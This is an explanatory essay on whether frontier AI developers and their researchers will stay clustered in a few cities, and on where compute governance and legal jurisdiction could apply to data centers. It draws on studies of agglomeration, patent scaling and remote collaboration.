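# Will frontier AI development stay in a few cities, and where should compute governance apply?

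## What is being located, and what compute governance is

Companies that build the most capable AI models are often based far from the computers they use to build them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its headquarters in San Francisco. One of the largest groups of computers it uses is outside New Carlisle, a small town in northern Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, put the power capacity of the site's computers at 1,037 megawatts in October 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also has the full capacity of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, under a deal with SpaceX. A developer can therefore have its head office in California and train its models in Indiana or Tennessee. Where AI development is located depends on whether one counts head offices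 or data centers, and a government that wants to regulate such models has to decide where to inspect.

AI companies, researchers, data centers and chip production can each be concentrated in one place, but not necessarily the same place. Researchers mostly work near a head office, though it may not be the parent company's. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, while Google's are in California. Data centers, the buildings or campuses that house the machines, need electricity and land on a scale that few cities can offer. Epoch AI finds that the three largest by computing power are in Memphis, Tennessee; Abilene, Texas; and New Carlisle, Indiana. Chip production is spread across several countries. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins trace it from Nvidia, the American market leader in design, to TSMC in Taiwan, which dominates fabrication,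 and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The location of AI researchers is therefore poor evidence of where data centers will be built, and vice versa.

A data center's operator, the company that runs the building, may be neither the owner of the chips nor the developer who uses them. Epoch AI lists Oracle as owner and OpenAI as user at Abilene. At Colossus 2, the larger of the two Memphis sites, SpaceX's AI business shares its machines with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

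### Frontier AI and the compute behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops being frontier once newer ones surpass it. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Compute is the computing power they use to train and run their models.

Compute can mean the speed of a chip or building, in arithmetic operations per second, or the total number of operations used to train a model (FLOP). To compare buildings that use different chips, Epoch AI converts their speeds into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, has about 818,000 H100-equivalents.

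Totals matter because lawmakers have used them. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, developers had to notify the US government of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A few months after the order, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, knew of no public model above that line. New Carlisle has a rated speed of 1.62 × 10²¹ operations per second, so the arithmetic for a single site now looks like this:

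10²⁶ ÷ (1.62 × 10²¹ per second) ≈ 62,000 seconds, or about 17 hours.

Real training runs fall well below the rated speed, and the rating is for low-precision arithmetic, so a few days would be more realistic. That is still a short time to reach a threshold that no known model had crossed in early 2024.

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. In training, software feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, compares its predictions with the right answers, and adjusts the numbers until the predictions improve. For a frontier model, this takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the numbers without changing them to answer a person's question. Sastry and colleagues think a few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy, but a popular model answers millions of people, which adds up to a lot of computing.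 The researchers cite an older Amazon estimate that inference made up 90 percent of its workload.

Distance also affects the two activities differently. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten specialists from cloud companies, research and policy, who explained that a developer can usually send a training job to a faraway data center without much loss of performance. Companies prefer to run products such as voice assistants closer to their customers, because users notice the delay.

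The same building can both train and serve models, though. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude." In October 2025 Semafor reported on Project Rainier, the Amazon system that includes New Carlisle and reaches into Pennsylvania and Mississippi. Most of the chips ran Claude for customers, but Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused that work when daytime demand returned. A rule for "training sites" would have to account for buildings that train models for only part of the day.

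### Why compute attracts regulators

Compute governance means governing AI by tracking, allocating or restricting the computing power it needs. Much of the later work on the subject builds on the case made by Sastry and colleagues, who compare compute with the other inputs to a model: data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public, and governments that respect civil liberties cannot ration people. Compute is hardware, and Sastry and colleagues argue that it is more detectable, excludable and quantifiable than the other inputs and has a more concentrated supply chain.

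AI data centers are detectable mostly because of their size. The largest can draw as much power as a mid-sized city, and they have to get rid of the heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of Abilene, where a close-up aerial image shows a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the group's analysts recognized as air-cooled chillers. Using images, permits and similar sources, the group had covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute by September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. A government could demand records that a research group cannot, and it would need them, because a photograph may not show who owns or uses the chips and cannot show which model is being trained. Nor does a data center's size establish that it is used for frontier AI, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably is not.

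Excludability means that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. A cloud company, which rents out computers over a network, can stop a customer's computation by disconnecting the customer. Ideas are harder to withhold. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A finished model is also hard to control once someone has copied its numbers, because shutting down the chips that trained it doesn't remove the copy. This is why Sastry and colleagues put so much weight on the training stage.

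An inspector can measure the quantity of compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, which is how people arrive at figures such as 818,000 H100-equivalents for a site in Indiana. There is no equivalent unit for researchers. The usual substitute is the citation count, which favors older scientists and means different things in different fields.

The supply chain is narrow enough that a few firms can hold up everyone else. A factory that cannot buy ASML's machines, for example, has great trouble making the most advanced chips efficiently. Sastry and colleagues also pointed to Nvidia, which then had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs, the type of chip that most developers used. That point is now slightly dated, because Amazon fills New Carlisle with chips of its own design and Google does the same in its data centers. Challengers outside the United States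 remain small. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Sastry and colleagues name three ways a government could use compute, which are visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is knowing who is building and running what. Norway, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note, has required data center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Allocation is steering compute toward some people and away from others. The US National AI Research Resource, a public program, gives academics access to machines they could not otherwise afford, while the US export controls of October 2022 barred the sale of leading AI chips to Chinese organizations. Enforcement is making developers follow the rules. If a developer broke a safety law, a regulator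 could order cloud companies to stop renting machines to it. A more unusual proposal is to build chips with a physical limit on their connections to other chips, so that nobody could link enough of them for a forbidden training run.

The categories overlap, since cutting off an offender is also a way of allocating compute, and the nineteen authors disagree about which measures would be wise. They acknowledge that compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. A small specialized model may be dangerous with very little compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount that any given ability requires. They also acknowledge that a regulator who monitored every computer would learn far too much about everybody. They would therefore leave small-scale computing alone and apply the rules only to industrial quantities of AI chips. This approach seems a fair fit for the training of frontier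 models, but it is a much worse fit for a model that has already leaked.

### On what authority a government can act

Even if a government can find and switch off a machine, it needs the legal right to do so. International lawyers treat this as a question of jurisdiction, and they distinguish the authority to make law from the authority to enforce it. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, examines how the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law, handles the two. To make law, a state needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it regulates. For AI, the most important connections are territory, nationality and access to the state's market.

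Territory is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. A state may make law for people, property and conduct inside its borders, and it can send its own officials to enforce it. Local governments routinely use the same kind of power. Memphis councilors, for example, rejected an 18-month moratorium on data centers and chose a 135-day pause on new applications, the trade directory Baxtel reported. They could do this wherever the applicants had their head offices. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind and note that every state has it, though a state without AI data centers has little to apply it to.

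Nationality lets a state bind its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement agencies can obtain warrants for data that a US company holds, wherever the data center is. To see how far this principle might extend to AI, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data center projects outside the United States. They found that American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value. This figure is approximate because they could not identify an operator for another 36 percent of the value, but it shows that a country can host a data center and still share authority over it with the United States.

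The third basis is the market. A government can set conditions for selling to its residents, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues name the European Union as the power with this leverage over AI developers. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models there, wherever they are established. In law, this is more an extension of territory than a separate principle. The sale takes place inside the border, and the Restatement, as quoted in H2O's online casebook page *Territorial Principle*, also recognizes a state's authority over conduct elsewhere that has "a substantial effect within its territory." In a 1993 antitrust case that Ryngaert cites, the US Supreme Court used this effects rule to apply American law to British reinsurance companies whose dealings had hurt insurers in the United States, although Britain already had its own rules for them. Exclusion from a market is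 a weak threat against a developer that sells nothing there or keeps its best model for its own use.

Several governments can claim authority over the same machines. For the site at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, Epoch AI lists the British company Nscale as owner and the American company Microsoft as user. Portugal, Britain and the United States may each make laws that affect the site, but British or American inspectors could not enter without Portugal's consent, and a foreign order would work only as far as the company chose to comply or could be made to.

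The international difficulty doesn't arise in Indiana, because the US government has jurisdiction over the territory, the company and the market. But the same difficulty arises between states. Anthropic's head office is in California and the data center buildings are in Indiana, so a state law that applies to one may not cover the other.

The first question is whether frontier AI developers and their researchers will stay in a few cities. Some expect them to stay clustered because complex work has gathered in large cities for more than a century, even as communication became far cheaper. Others expect them to disperse as working at a distance becomes less of a burden on firms and researchers than crowding together. The second question is where rules on compute should apply. Some would have governments regulate the data centers within their borders. Others would regulate developers and cloud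 providers wherever their machines are. A third group would regulate the few firms that make and sell the chips, before anyone decides where the chips will go.

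## The case that frontier AI will stay in a few cities

The forecast that frontier AI will stay in a few cities is about companies and their researchers, since the largest data centers are mostly elsewhere already. It is supported by a long record of high-tech inventors clustering in a few cities. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) found that the ten largest city clusters held 69 percent of American inventors in computer science and 77 percent in semiconductors. These shares were larger in 2007 than in 1971, even though the internet and cheap video calls arrived in between.

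Firms in San Francisco, Boston and Seattle, the cities Moretti mentions, pay more for labor and property than they would elsewhere. Firms that stay are presumably getting something in return. Most of the argument is about what they get and whether AI companies will keep needing it.

### What firms get for the higher rent

Agglomeration is the gathering of firms and workers in one place because being near each other makes them more productive. Economists usually give three reasons for it: sharing, matching and learning. Fritsch and Wyrwich (2020) explain these reasons clearly in *Is Innovation (Increasingly) Concentrated in Large Cities?*, though they doubt that the effect is very large.

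Sharing means that many firms use something none of them could support alone, such as a research university, a law firm that handles only technology licenses, or an investor who can judge a half-finished research idea. These need a steady supply of customers, which they find where the firms already are.

Matching means finding the right person for a job. Suppose an engineer knows how to keep a training run going when some of its tens of thousands of chips fail. Few employers in the world need that skill. If several of them are in one metropolitan area, the engineer can change jobs without moving, and a company can hire without persuading a family to relocate. Specializing so narrowly is also less risky for the engineer, who would not have to leave town if one employer failed.

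Learning is the spread of ideas among people who work near each other, including those at rival firms. Moretti traces this concept to the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that in such places "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries."

The benefits of having suppliers, recruits and conversation nearby all grow as more firms arrive, which makes a city cluster hard to leave. A company that moved to a cheaper city alone would save on rent but lose these advantages. It would do better if its competitors moved too, but it cannot make them. A cluster can therefore last long after the original reason for its location has gone, even if a cheaper site would suit everyone equally well.

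Concentration in cities also has drawbacks. Fritsch and Wyrwich list crime, pollution and congestion, and add that the easy flow of knowledge is a disadvantage for a firm that wants to keep its knowledge secret. This could be a serious problem for a frontier developer, whose methods are very valuable to nearby rivals. But those rivals leak knowledge too, and a developer that left would learn less about what they were doing.

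### Why complex work gathers more than simple work

Furniture makers can also share suppliers and hire from a local pool, so sharing, matching and learning don't by themselves explain why software firms cluster so much more than furniture makers do. Balland, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Complex Economic Activities Concentrate in Large Cities* that the difference comes from complexity, meaning how much specialized knowledge people must combine to do an activity.

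Balland and colleagues reason that as a field accumulates knowledge, no one can master all of it, so people specialize more narrowly. Each piece of work then needs more specialists, who have to find each other and coordinate. A large city makes both easier because it has more specialists and more occasions for them to meet. Part of what they know is also tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and can't easily write down. Balland and colleagues argue that this knowledge resides in networks of people and is hard to share through digital channels. If they are right, cheaper communication would let simple work leave the big cities while complex work stayed.

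To test this they needed a measure of how strongly an activity favors large cities, and they used the scaling exponent. They assumed that a city's output in some activity follows a power law:

output = constant × population^β

The exponent β is the number to watch. If β is 1, a city with twice the people has twice the output, and output per person is the same everywhere. Above 1, output rises faster than population. The least complex patents in recent decades have an exponent a little under 1.2, and the most complex have one of almost 1.8. For a city twice the size of another, the arithmetic gives:

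- at β = 1.1, 2^1.1 ≈ 2.1 times the output, or about 7 percent more per person;
- at β = 1.8, 2^1.8 ≈ 3.5 times the output, or about 74 percent more per person.

The gap widens with size. A city ten times as large as another would have about 13 times the output at β = 1.1 and about 63 times at β = 1.8. These figures compare different cities at one date, so they don't imply that a particular city would get 3.5 times as many complex patents if its population doubled.

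Balland and colleagues used data from 353 metropolitan areas in the United States to estimate exponents for categories of patents, research papers, industry output and employment by occupation. They divided patents into 30 technologies, for instance, and papers into 23 scientific fields. Patents for computer hardware and software had an exponent of 1.57, while patents for pipes and joints had one of 1.1. The researchers then compared each category's exponent with a rough measure of its complexity.

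| Activity | Exponent for the whole activity | Measure of complexity | Correlation between complexity and exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1.26 | How recently the technical subclasses that a patent draws on first appeared | 0.82 |
| Research papers | 1.54 | Average number of authors | 0.72 |
| Industries (economic output) | 1.11 | Workers' average years of education | 0.70 |
| Occupations (jobs) | 1.04 | Workers' average years of education | 0.62 |

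These are strong correlations for social science. Squaring them shows that the share of the variation in exponents associated with complexity ranges from about 38 percent for occupations to 67 percent for technologies. The team avoided measures of complexity that use information about location, since those could have produced the correlations automatically. But each correlation rests on a few dozen categories at most, and the measures are crude. Years of schooling, for example, could correlate with the exponents because graduates like living in big cities.

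The study's historical findings are the most relevant to a forecast. Using patent records from 1850 onward, Balland and colleagues ranked each decade's technologies by the newness of the knowledge they combined and calculated separate exponents for the top and bottom quarters. The top quarter's exponent rose from about 1.15 in 1870 to about 1.55 by the 1930s, stayed roughly level for some decades, then climbed again after the 1970s and reached almost 1.8 in 2010. The bottom quarter's exponent peaked in 1960 and later fell below 1.2. The gap therefore widened while computers and digital networks spread, as one would expect if cheap communication allowed only the simpler work to leave large cities.

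Frontier AI research would probably score high on all of these measures, because it draws on recent techniques and its teams are large and highly educated. In the 2018 version of their study, Balland and colleagues named artificial intelligence, along with pharmaceuticals and data services, among the activities whose firms could "continue to concentrate in a few large cities." They left that sentence out of the version they published two years later.

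### Whether nearness makes people more productive

City size and patents could be correlated even if working near other inventors has no benefit. Talented people may prefer large cities but would have invented just as much in small ones. In that case, a company could move its best researchers to a small city in Nebraska without reducing their output. The forecast that frontier AI will stay in a few cities is much stronger if working in those cities makes researchers more productive.

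Moretti's study was for some years the leading evidence that inventors are more productive in larger clusters. He used American patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to follow 109,846 highly productive inventors, comparing each inventor's output across years. He defined a cluster as the inventors in one research field and one city in a given year. He estimated that the elasticity of an inventor's output with respect to cluster size is 0.0662, so a cluster 10 percent larger is associated with about 0.6 or 0.7 percent more patents per inventor. Doubling the cluster would add nearly 5 percent.

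Clusters differ enormously in size, so this effect is larger than it sounds. Moretti calculated what would happen if every city had an equal number of the same inventors in each field. Computer scientists in the San Francisco area would be 22.5 percent less productive, and those in Memphis would be 23 percent more productive. Because far more inventors work in the large clusters, the losses would outweigh the gains, and the country would produce about 11 percent fewer patents in a year. Computer science patents would fall by about 13 percent.

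Moretti also studied the shrinking cluster of inventors in Rochester, New York. Kodak employed more than half of the city's inventors in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed Kodak's film business, and by 2007 the number of inventors in Rochester had fallen by about half relative to other cities. Moretti examined Rochester inventors who had never depended on Kodak or on photography, and found that their output fell by about 20 percent compared with that of similar people elsewhere. This is much more than his elasticity of 0.0662 predicts, since losing half a cluster should reduce the remaining inventors' output by only about 4 percent. Either the benefits of nearness were much larger in Rochester than in the country as a whole, or the collapse of the city's main employer hurt these inventors in other ways.

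Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title, reexamined the two tests that Moretti used to show cause and effect and found errors in both. In one, Moretti tracked inventors before and after they changed cities, to see whether their output rose only after the move. The calculation did not use the change in cluster size from the move, and when Wiebe corrected this, he found no effect. Moretti's other test predicted a cluster's growth from its firms' hiring in other cities, which should be unrelated to local conditions such as subsidies. A coding error made the program subtract figures for one city from figures for another. After this was corrected, the result was no longer statistically significant.

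Wiebe still found the correlation in a cleaned-up sample, with an elasticity of 0.0588, slightly below Moretti's. He also allows that his null result for movers may be due to errors in the data about who moved and when. But the 11 percent figure is no longer a reliable estimate of the loss from spreading inventors out, because it assumes that the correlation is causal. *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe's plain-language account of the work, lists ten problems. One is that the elasticity is much larger in large clusters than Moretti reported, so if it were causal, the loss from dispersal could be about three times his estimate. Another is that patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each, possibly because big firms file many of them for use in lawsuits. Adjusting for quality as well brings the estimated loss back to about Moretti's figure.

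*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) provides better causal evidence, using differences and changes in American states' tax rates on high incomes. When a state raises its top rate, some of its best inventors leave. The places they move to did not cause them to leave, so any later rise in patenting there is more likely to result from their arrival. Murata and Nakajima estimated that one additional top inventor raised patenting by people already in the area by 6 percent, or about five patents a year in an area with the average output of 86.

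They also separated locals who shared an employer or a patent with the newcomer from those who did not. Patenting by the unconnected group still rose by 4 percent. This is close to what Marshall had in mind, since these people had no formal reason to learn from the newcomer. The method depends on the assumption that tax rates in one state affect patenting in another only through the people who move, which nobody can fully verify.

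Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, tried to observe the learning directly. They used location records that smartphone apps had collected in 2016 and 2017 to identify more than 51,000 phones whose owners regularly spent time in the offices of patenting firms within 50 miles of Stanford University. They counted two phones in the same place at the same time as a meeting, and checked whether firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more often.

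Firms whose workers met more often did cite each other more, but people arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so shared interests might explain both the meetings and the citations. To address this, Atkin and colleagues compared each pair of firms with a pair of their neighbors, one next door to each firm, in industries that have no dealings with each other. If the neighbors' workers often cross paths, it is probably because of the roads, housing and coffee shops, and the same geography will bring workers from the original two firms together as well. Using only the variation in meetings that the neighbors' encounters predicted, they estimated that a quarter fewer meetings in Silicon Valley would mean about 8 percent fewer citations between firms. Their tests suggested that chance encounters accounted for much of the effect.

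Atkin and colleagues also estimated that if a quarter of office workers stayed at home, meetings would fall by 17 percent and citations by 5.2 percent. The drop in citations is evidence that people learn from meeting in person, but a company might well accept a loss of 5 percent in exchange for much lower rent. Citations are also only an indirect measure of learning, and inventions need not fall by the same amount. Atkin and colleagues caution that Silicon Valley is known for this sort of in-person exchange and that the effect may be weaker in other places.

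These estimates are much smaller than the scaling exponents might suggest. At an exponent of 1.57, a city twice as large has about three times as many software patents, or nearly 50 percent more per resident. If it also has three times as many software inventors, Moretti's elasticity, taken at face value, would make each of them only 7 or 8 percent more productive. Most of the difference in patents between large and small cities would then come from the number of inventors. Fritsch and Wyrwich make the same point about scaling in general. This weakens the claim that researchers do far better work in a big cluster, but it doesn't much weaken the forecast, because people who gathered for jobs and colleagues may be just as slow to leave.

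### From patents to frontier AI

The historical trend is less smooth for all patents than for the most complex ones. Balland and colleagues found that the exponent for all patents rose until 1930 and then stayed roughly flat until 2000, so invention as a whole did not become more urban between those years. The later increase was in the most complex quarter, and the technologies in that quarter change from decade to decade because the ranking depends on how new the underlying knowledge is.

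Individual technologies follow a different course. Balland and colleagues describe a long cycle in which a technology concentrates in its heyday and disperses as it matures, a pattern also examined in studies of how technologies spread. In the mid-nineteenth century, the most concentrated patents were for machinery and a mixed group of mostly textiles. Electrical inventions accounted for most of the rise in concentration after 1870. Computers and communications, along with drugs and medicine, took the lead after 1950.

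The forecast depends on which of these frontier AI resembles. Like the top quarter of patents, frontier AI always consists of the newest work. As long as each generation of models requires new know-how, the work could remain concentrated even as last year's methods spread everywhere. But if the methods stabilize and developers mostly repeat them with more chips, frontier AI would look more like textiles after 1850. The patent record is compatible with both outcomes.

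This record is also American, and the United States is unusual. Fritsch and Wyrwich compared the share of patents from metropolitan areas with more than 1.5 million people in thirteen countries. In 2014 it was 83 percent in the United States and 93 percent in South Korea, but only 36 percent in Germany. Between 2000 and 2014 the share rose in the United States, Japan and Sweden and fell in the other ten countries. In Britain the large metropolitan areas had 39 percent of the population and just under 35 percent of the patents. Those British figures alone would have given little reason to expect a developer like Google DeepMind in London.

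Other international comparisons give the argument more support. The OECD's *On the concentration of innovation in top cities in the digital age* reports that a tenth of cities accounted for 64 percent of applications to the European Patent Office from 2010 to 2014, and that digital technologies were more concentrated than others. *Boosting, sorting and complexity* (Broekel, Knuepling and Mewes, 2023) examined 569 technologies in 33 countries and confirmed that complex ones gather in large cities. It also found that complexity contributed little to large cities' overall advantage in innovation. In most countries, a more important reason was that technologies that produce many patents happened to be located there. For a forecast about frontier AI, a single complex technology, the finding that complex technologies gather in large cities matters more than the finding about what explains those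 cities' overall advantage.

Patents are a doubtful guide to AI research wherever they come from. Fritsch and Wyrwich note that many firms protect their inventions in other ways, and that some take out several patents on one idea to block rivals. Arcaute and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, found places in England and Wales with more than 180,000 people and no recorded patents in ten years, and concluded that patents may be an inadequate measure of innovation. The problem is worse for frontier AI, because a developer's most valuable knowledge includes which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run, and a company has good reason to keep that secret. Because this knowledge is tacit, or at least secret, patent counts may understate how much proximity matters in AI. Or they may overstate it, because secretive companies try to prevent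 the kind of exchange between firms that Atkin and colleagues measured. Research papers avoid some of these problems, and their exponent of 1.54 is higher than the one for patents, but they also leave out whatever companies choose not to publish.

The data also predate today's frontier models. Balland and colleagues' patent series ends in 2010, Murata and Nakajima's in 2009 and Moretti's in 2007. In *Winner Takes All?*, Chattergoon and Kerr looked at more recent patents and found that software had grown to about half of the total and was highly concentrated in technology centers. But patenting outside software had been stable in most cities, and they suggested that the growing concentration of invention "may be nearing its end." That would be compatible with software, and AI with it, staying where it is, but it gives less support to the idea that the pull of a few cities will keep getting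 stronger.

A rival explanation for why complexity and city size go together is inequality within cities. *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities* (Arvidsson, Lovsjö and Keuschnigg, 2023) used records of individuals in Europe and the United States and found that a small number of exceptionally productive or well-connected people contribute far more than their share to a city's total. Large cities have more extreme cases, and this difference accounted for 36 to 80 percent of the scaling effects that earlier researchers had reported and 56 to 87 percent of the variation in scaling between more and less complex activities. If this is right, an ordinary engineer gains much less from a big city than the averages imply. The future location of frontier AI would then depend heavily on where a few hundred or a few thousand people want to live, and a developer that persuaded enough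 of them to move might take much of the advantage with it.

The scaling law relates output to population, so if it holds for AI, it predicts more output in New York than in the smaller San Francisco Bay Area. But Murata and Nakajima's figures for 1977 to 2009 show about 225,000 patents by local inventors in the two commuting zones around San Francisco and San Jose, against about 132,000 in New York City and northern New Jersey combined. Balland and colleagues report that the Bay Area's share of American patents rose from 12 percent in 2000 to more than 18 percent fifteen years later, far more than population growth could explain. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, recommend separating the part of a city's performance that its size predicts from the part that is peculiar to the city, and the second part accounts for most of what makes the Bay Area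 remarkable.

Chattergoon and Kerr found that, outside software, technology centers gained patent share entirely at the expense of the five cities that had been the largest in 1980. If size alone had determined where patents went, those five cities should have gained share. Universities, immigrant inventors and new companies all contributed to the shift, and apparently tax policy did too. Murata and Nakajima estimated how local patenting would have differed if every state had taxed high earners at the same average rate. By their estimate, the existing tax differences reduced patenting by as much as 65 percent in some areas and raised it by as much as 72 percent in others, and nearly three-quarters of the effect came from top inventors moving.

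## The case that frontier AI will spread out

If state tax rates can lead top inventors to move, a long-established city cluster is less secure than it looks. The three main arguments for expecting frontier AI to spread are that new technologies have usually moved beyond the places where they were invented, that teams can now work together at a distance, and that AI agents have begun to do some of the research. Dispersal would be the better forecast if most new research jobs at frontier developers appeared in other cities, even if the existing offices in San Francisco stayed open.

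### How technologies leave their birthplaces

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, tracked how new technologies spread across the United States. They found phrases associated with each technology by analyzing patents, job postings and earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Job postings with these phrases show where employers want people to work with the technology and how skilled those people need to be.

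Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, the line of cities from Boston to Washington, produced 56 percent of the technologies with the most economic impact, a higher concentration than for patents in general. But as a technology matured and employers needed more people to work with it, hiring spread to other parts of the country and to less skilled workers. The think tank ITIF (2021), citing an earlier version of the study, noted that the average income of people hired for these jobs fell by 15 percent within the technology's first decade. If AI follows the same course, skills that are rare today will become common, and companies in many cities will be able to hire for them.

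This argument is weakened by how slowly hiring spreads. Kalyani and colleagues estimate that it takes around 50 years to spread out fully. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so on that estimate the spread would finish in about 2067. Jobs at frontier developers would also be among the last to move, because hiring spread most slowly for high-skill positions, and the places that pioneered a technology remained the center of its high-skill work for decades. A hospital in Ohio that hires someone to manage its AI software adds to the spread of AI jobs, but that has little bearing on where developers put their researchers.

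Evidence on whether big cities still help inventors is more favorable to dispersal. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2015), in *Cities and Ideas*, examined nearly every US patent granted from 1836 to 2010. They indexed the words and short phrases in each patent, such as "microprocessor," and recorded the year when each one first appeared in any patent. This gave them the age of the newest idea that a patent drew on. They then picked out the 5 percent of patents with the newest ideas in each technology and year, and checked whether these came more often from densely populated cities. The simplest version of their model is:

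chance of being in the newest 5 percent = b × log(population density) + a constant for the technology and year

The constant is needed because software is a younger field than plumbing, so without it a city full of software companies would seem quick to adopt new ideas merely because of its industry. A positive b means that inventors in dense cities use newer ideas than others in the same field, and a b of zero means that location makes no difference. b could also be negative if the large established companies in big cities avoid ideas that threaten their existing products.

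According to a study summarized in *Why today's inventors can live anywhere* (Maas, 2015), inventors in a very dense city in the 1880s used new ideas about 25 percent more often than those in an average city. That advantage fell to 16 percent in the 1950s and 6 percent in the 1970s. By the 2000s it was 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

That title is too strong for AI research, because teams do most of it. Packalen and Bhattacharya also calculated results separately for lone inventors and teams. The table shows how much more often, in percent, inventors in very dense cities used new ideas than inventors in average cities.

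| Period | All patents | Lone inventors | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880s–1910s | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 1920s–1960s | 15 | 17 | 9 |
| 1970s–1980s | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 1990s–2000s | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Dense cities' advantage nearly disappeared among lone inventors. It fell among teams from 9 percent in the middle of the twentieth century to 6 percent at the end, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on how a new idea is defined. Under looser definitions, dense cities still had a lead of 6 or 7 percent in the 1990s and 2000s.

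Another problem is that invention can cluster in a place that isn't dense. New York and its New Jersey neighbor were the densest metropolitan areas throughout the period. If the newest ideas moved from there to the office parks of Silicon Valley, density would matter less even though invention was still clustered. In one of their checks, Packalen and Bhattacharya used each city's density 50 years earlier to predict its current density, and the densest cities came out slightly behind the others in the 1990s and 2000s. That result is consistent with invention moving from old centers to new ones.

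Very large cities may also bring only modest gains to the economy as a whole. The economists Turner and Weil report that the 27 largest American metropolitan areas, a tenth of the total, had 47 percent of the population and 65 percent of the patents in 2010. Yet they estimate that if no city had grown beyond a million people since 1900, national output in 2010 would have been only 8 percent lower. This suggests that the economy could be more dispersed without losing much output. But a frontier developer competes with a handful of others and might care a great deal about being a few percent slower.

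*150 years of the geography of innovation* (Andrews and Whalley, 2021) uses newly available data on inventors' locations to track where patents come from over a longer period. It finds that patenting today is about as concentrated as it was in the decades after the Civil War. Since 1945, the top 1 percent of places have driven the changes in national concentration. Leading regions have tended to keep their lead, but this tendency appears to have weakened over time.

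These histories conflict with the idea of a steady rise in concentration since 1850. Concentration was already high at the start of Andrews and Whalley's data, so any later increase must have made up for an earlier fall. Packalen and Bhattacharya's measure mostly declined from the 1880s onward. The steep rise that Balland and colleagues found was in the most complex patents, and it paused for several decades. All three can be right because they measure different things. Balland and colleagues compared cities' output with their population, Andrews and Whalley measured the leading places' share of the national total, and Packalen and Bhattacharya measured how new the ideas were. A city could gain a larger share of the country's patents without its inventors using newer ideas than inventors elsewhere.

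The older record does weaken confidence that any particular city will keep its lead. If leading regions now lose their position more easily, San Francisco's lead in AI could be less durable than Moretti's figures for computer science would suggest. But another small group of cities could take its place, leaving frontier AI just as concentrated.

### Whether teams still need to share a building

In 1997 the journalist Frances Cairncross published *The Death of Distance*, whose title became shorthand for the forecast that cheap communication would free people and companies from location. Alfred Marshall had considered the effects of the "cheapening of the means of communication" much earlier. According to Packalen and Bhattacharya, he thought the growth of knowledge might come to depend mainly on production in the whole civilized world and only a little on location.

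Packalen and Bhattacharya's results give this forecast some support. In the 2000s, teams used new ideas about 28 percent more often than lone inventors did, while the advantage of working in a very dense city was 2 percent. An inventor's colleagues seem to matter much more than the density of the city. If a company can build an equally good team spread across five places, it could save on rent and lose very little. Packalen and Bhattacharya suggest that the internet may have helped by making new ideas easier to find and letting more people debate their merits.

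The dates don't fit the internet explanation very well, however. Most of the fall in big cities' advantage since the 1950s had happened by the 1970s, before ordinary inventors could use computer networks. The advantage then rose to 9 percent in the 1980s before it fell again. The internet could explain that last decline, but something else must have caused the earlier one. Inventors in the United States still used newer ideas than inventors abroad, which Packalen and Bhattacharya took as a sign that the debate was not yet fully global.

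Using a new idea is also easier than coming up with one. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analyzed 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. It found that teams whose members worked in different places were consistently less likely to make a breakthrough than teams in one place. Remote collaborators tended to work together on the later, technical stages of a project, where most of the necessary knowledge can be written down. They were less likely to help think of the idea and design the research, which rely more on tacit knowledge.

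This is the most serious objection to the death of distance, because a frontier developer depends on new ideas as well as careful execution. But the teams being compared chose how to organize themselves. Researchers may prefer to work on a promising but vague idea with someone nearby, and save remote collaboration for safer projects. If so, moving a remote team into one building would produce fewer extra breakthroughs than the comparison implies.

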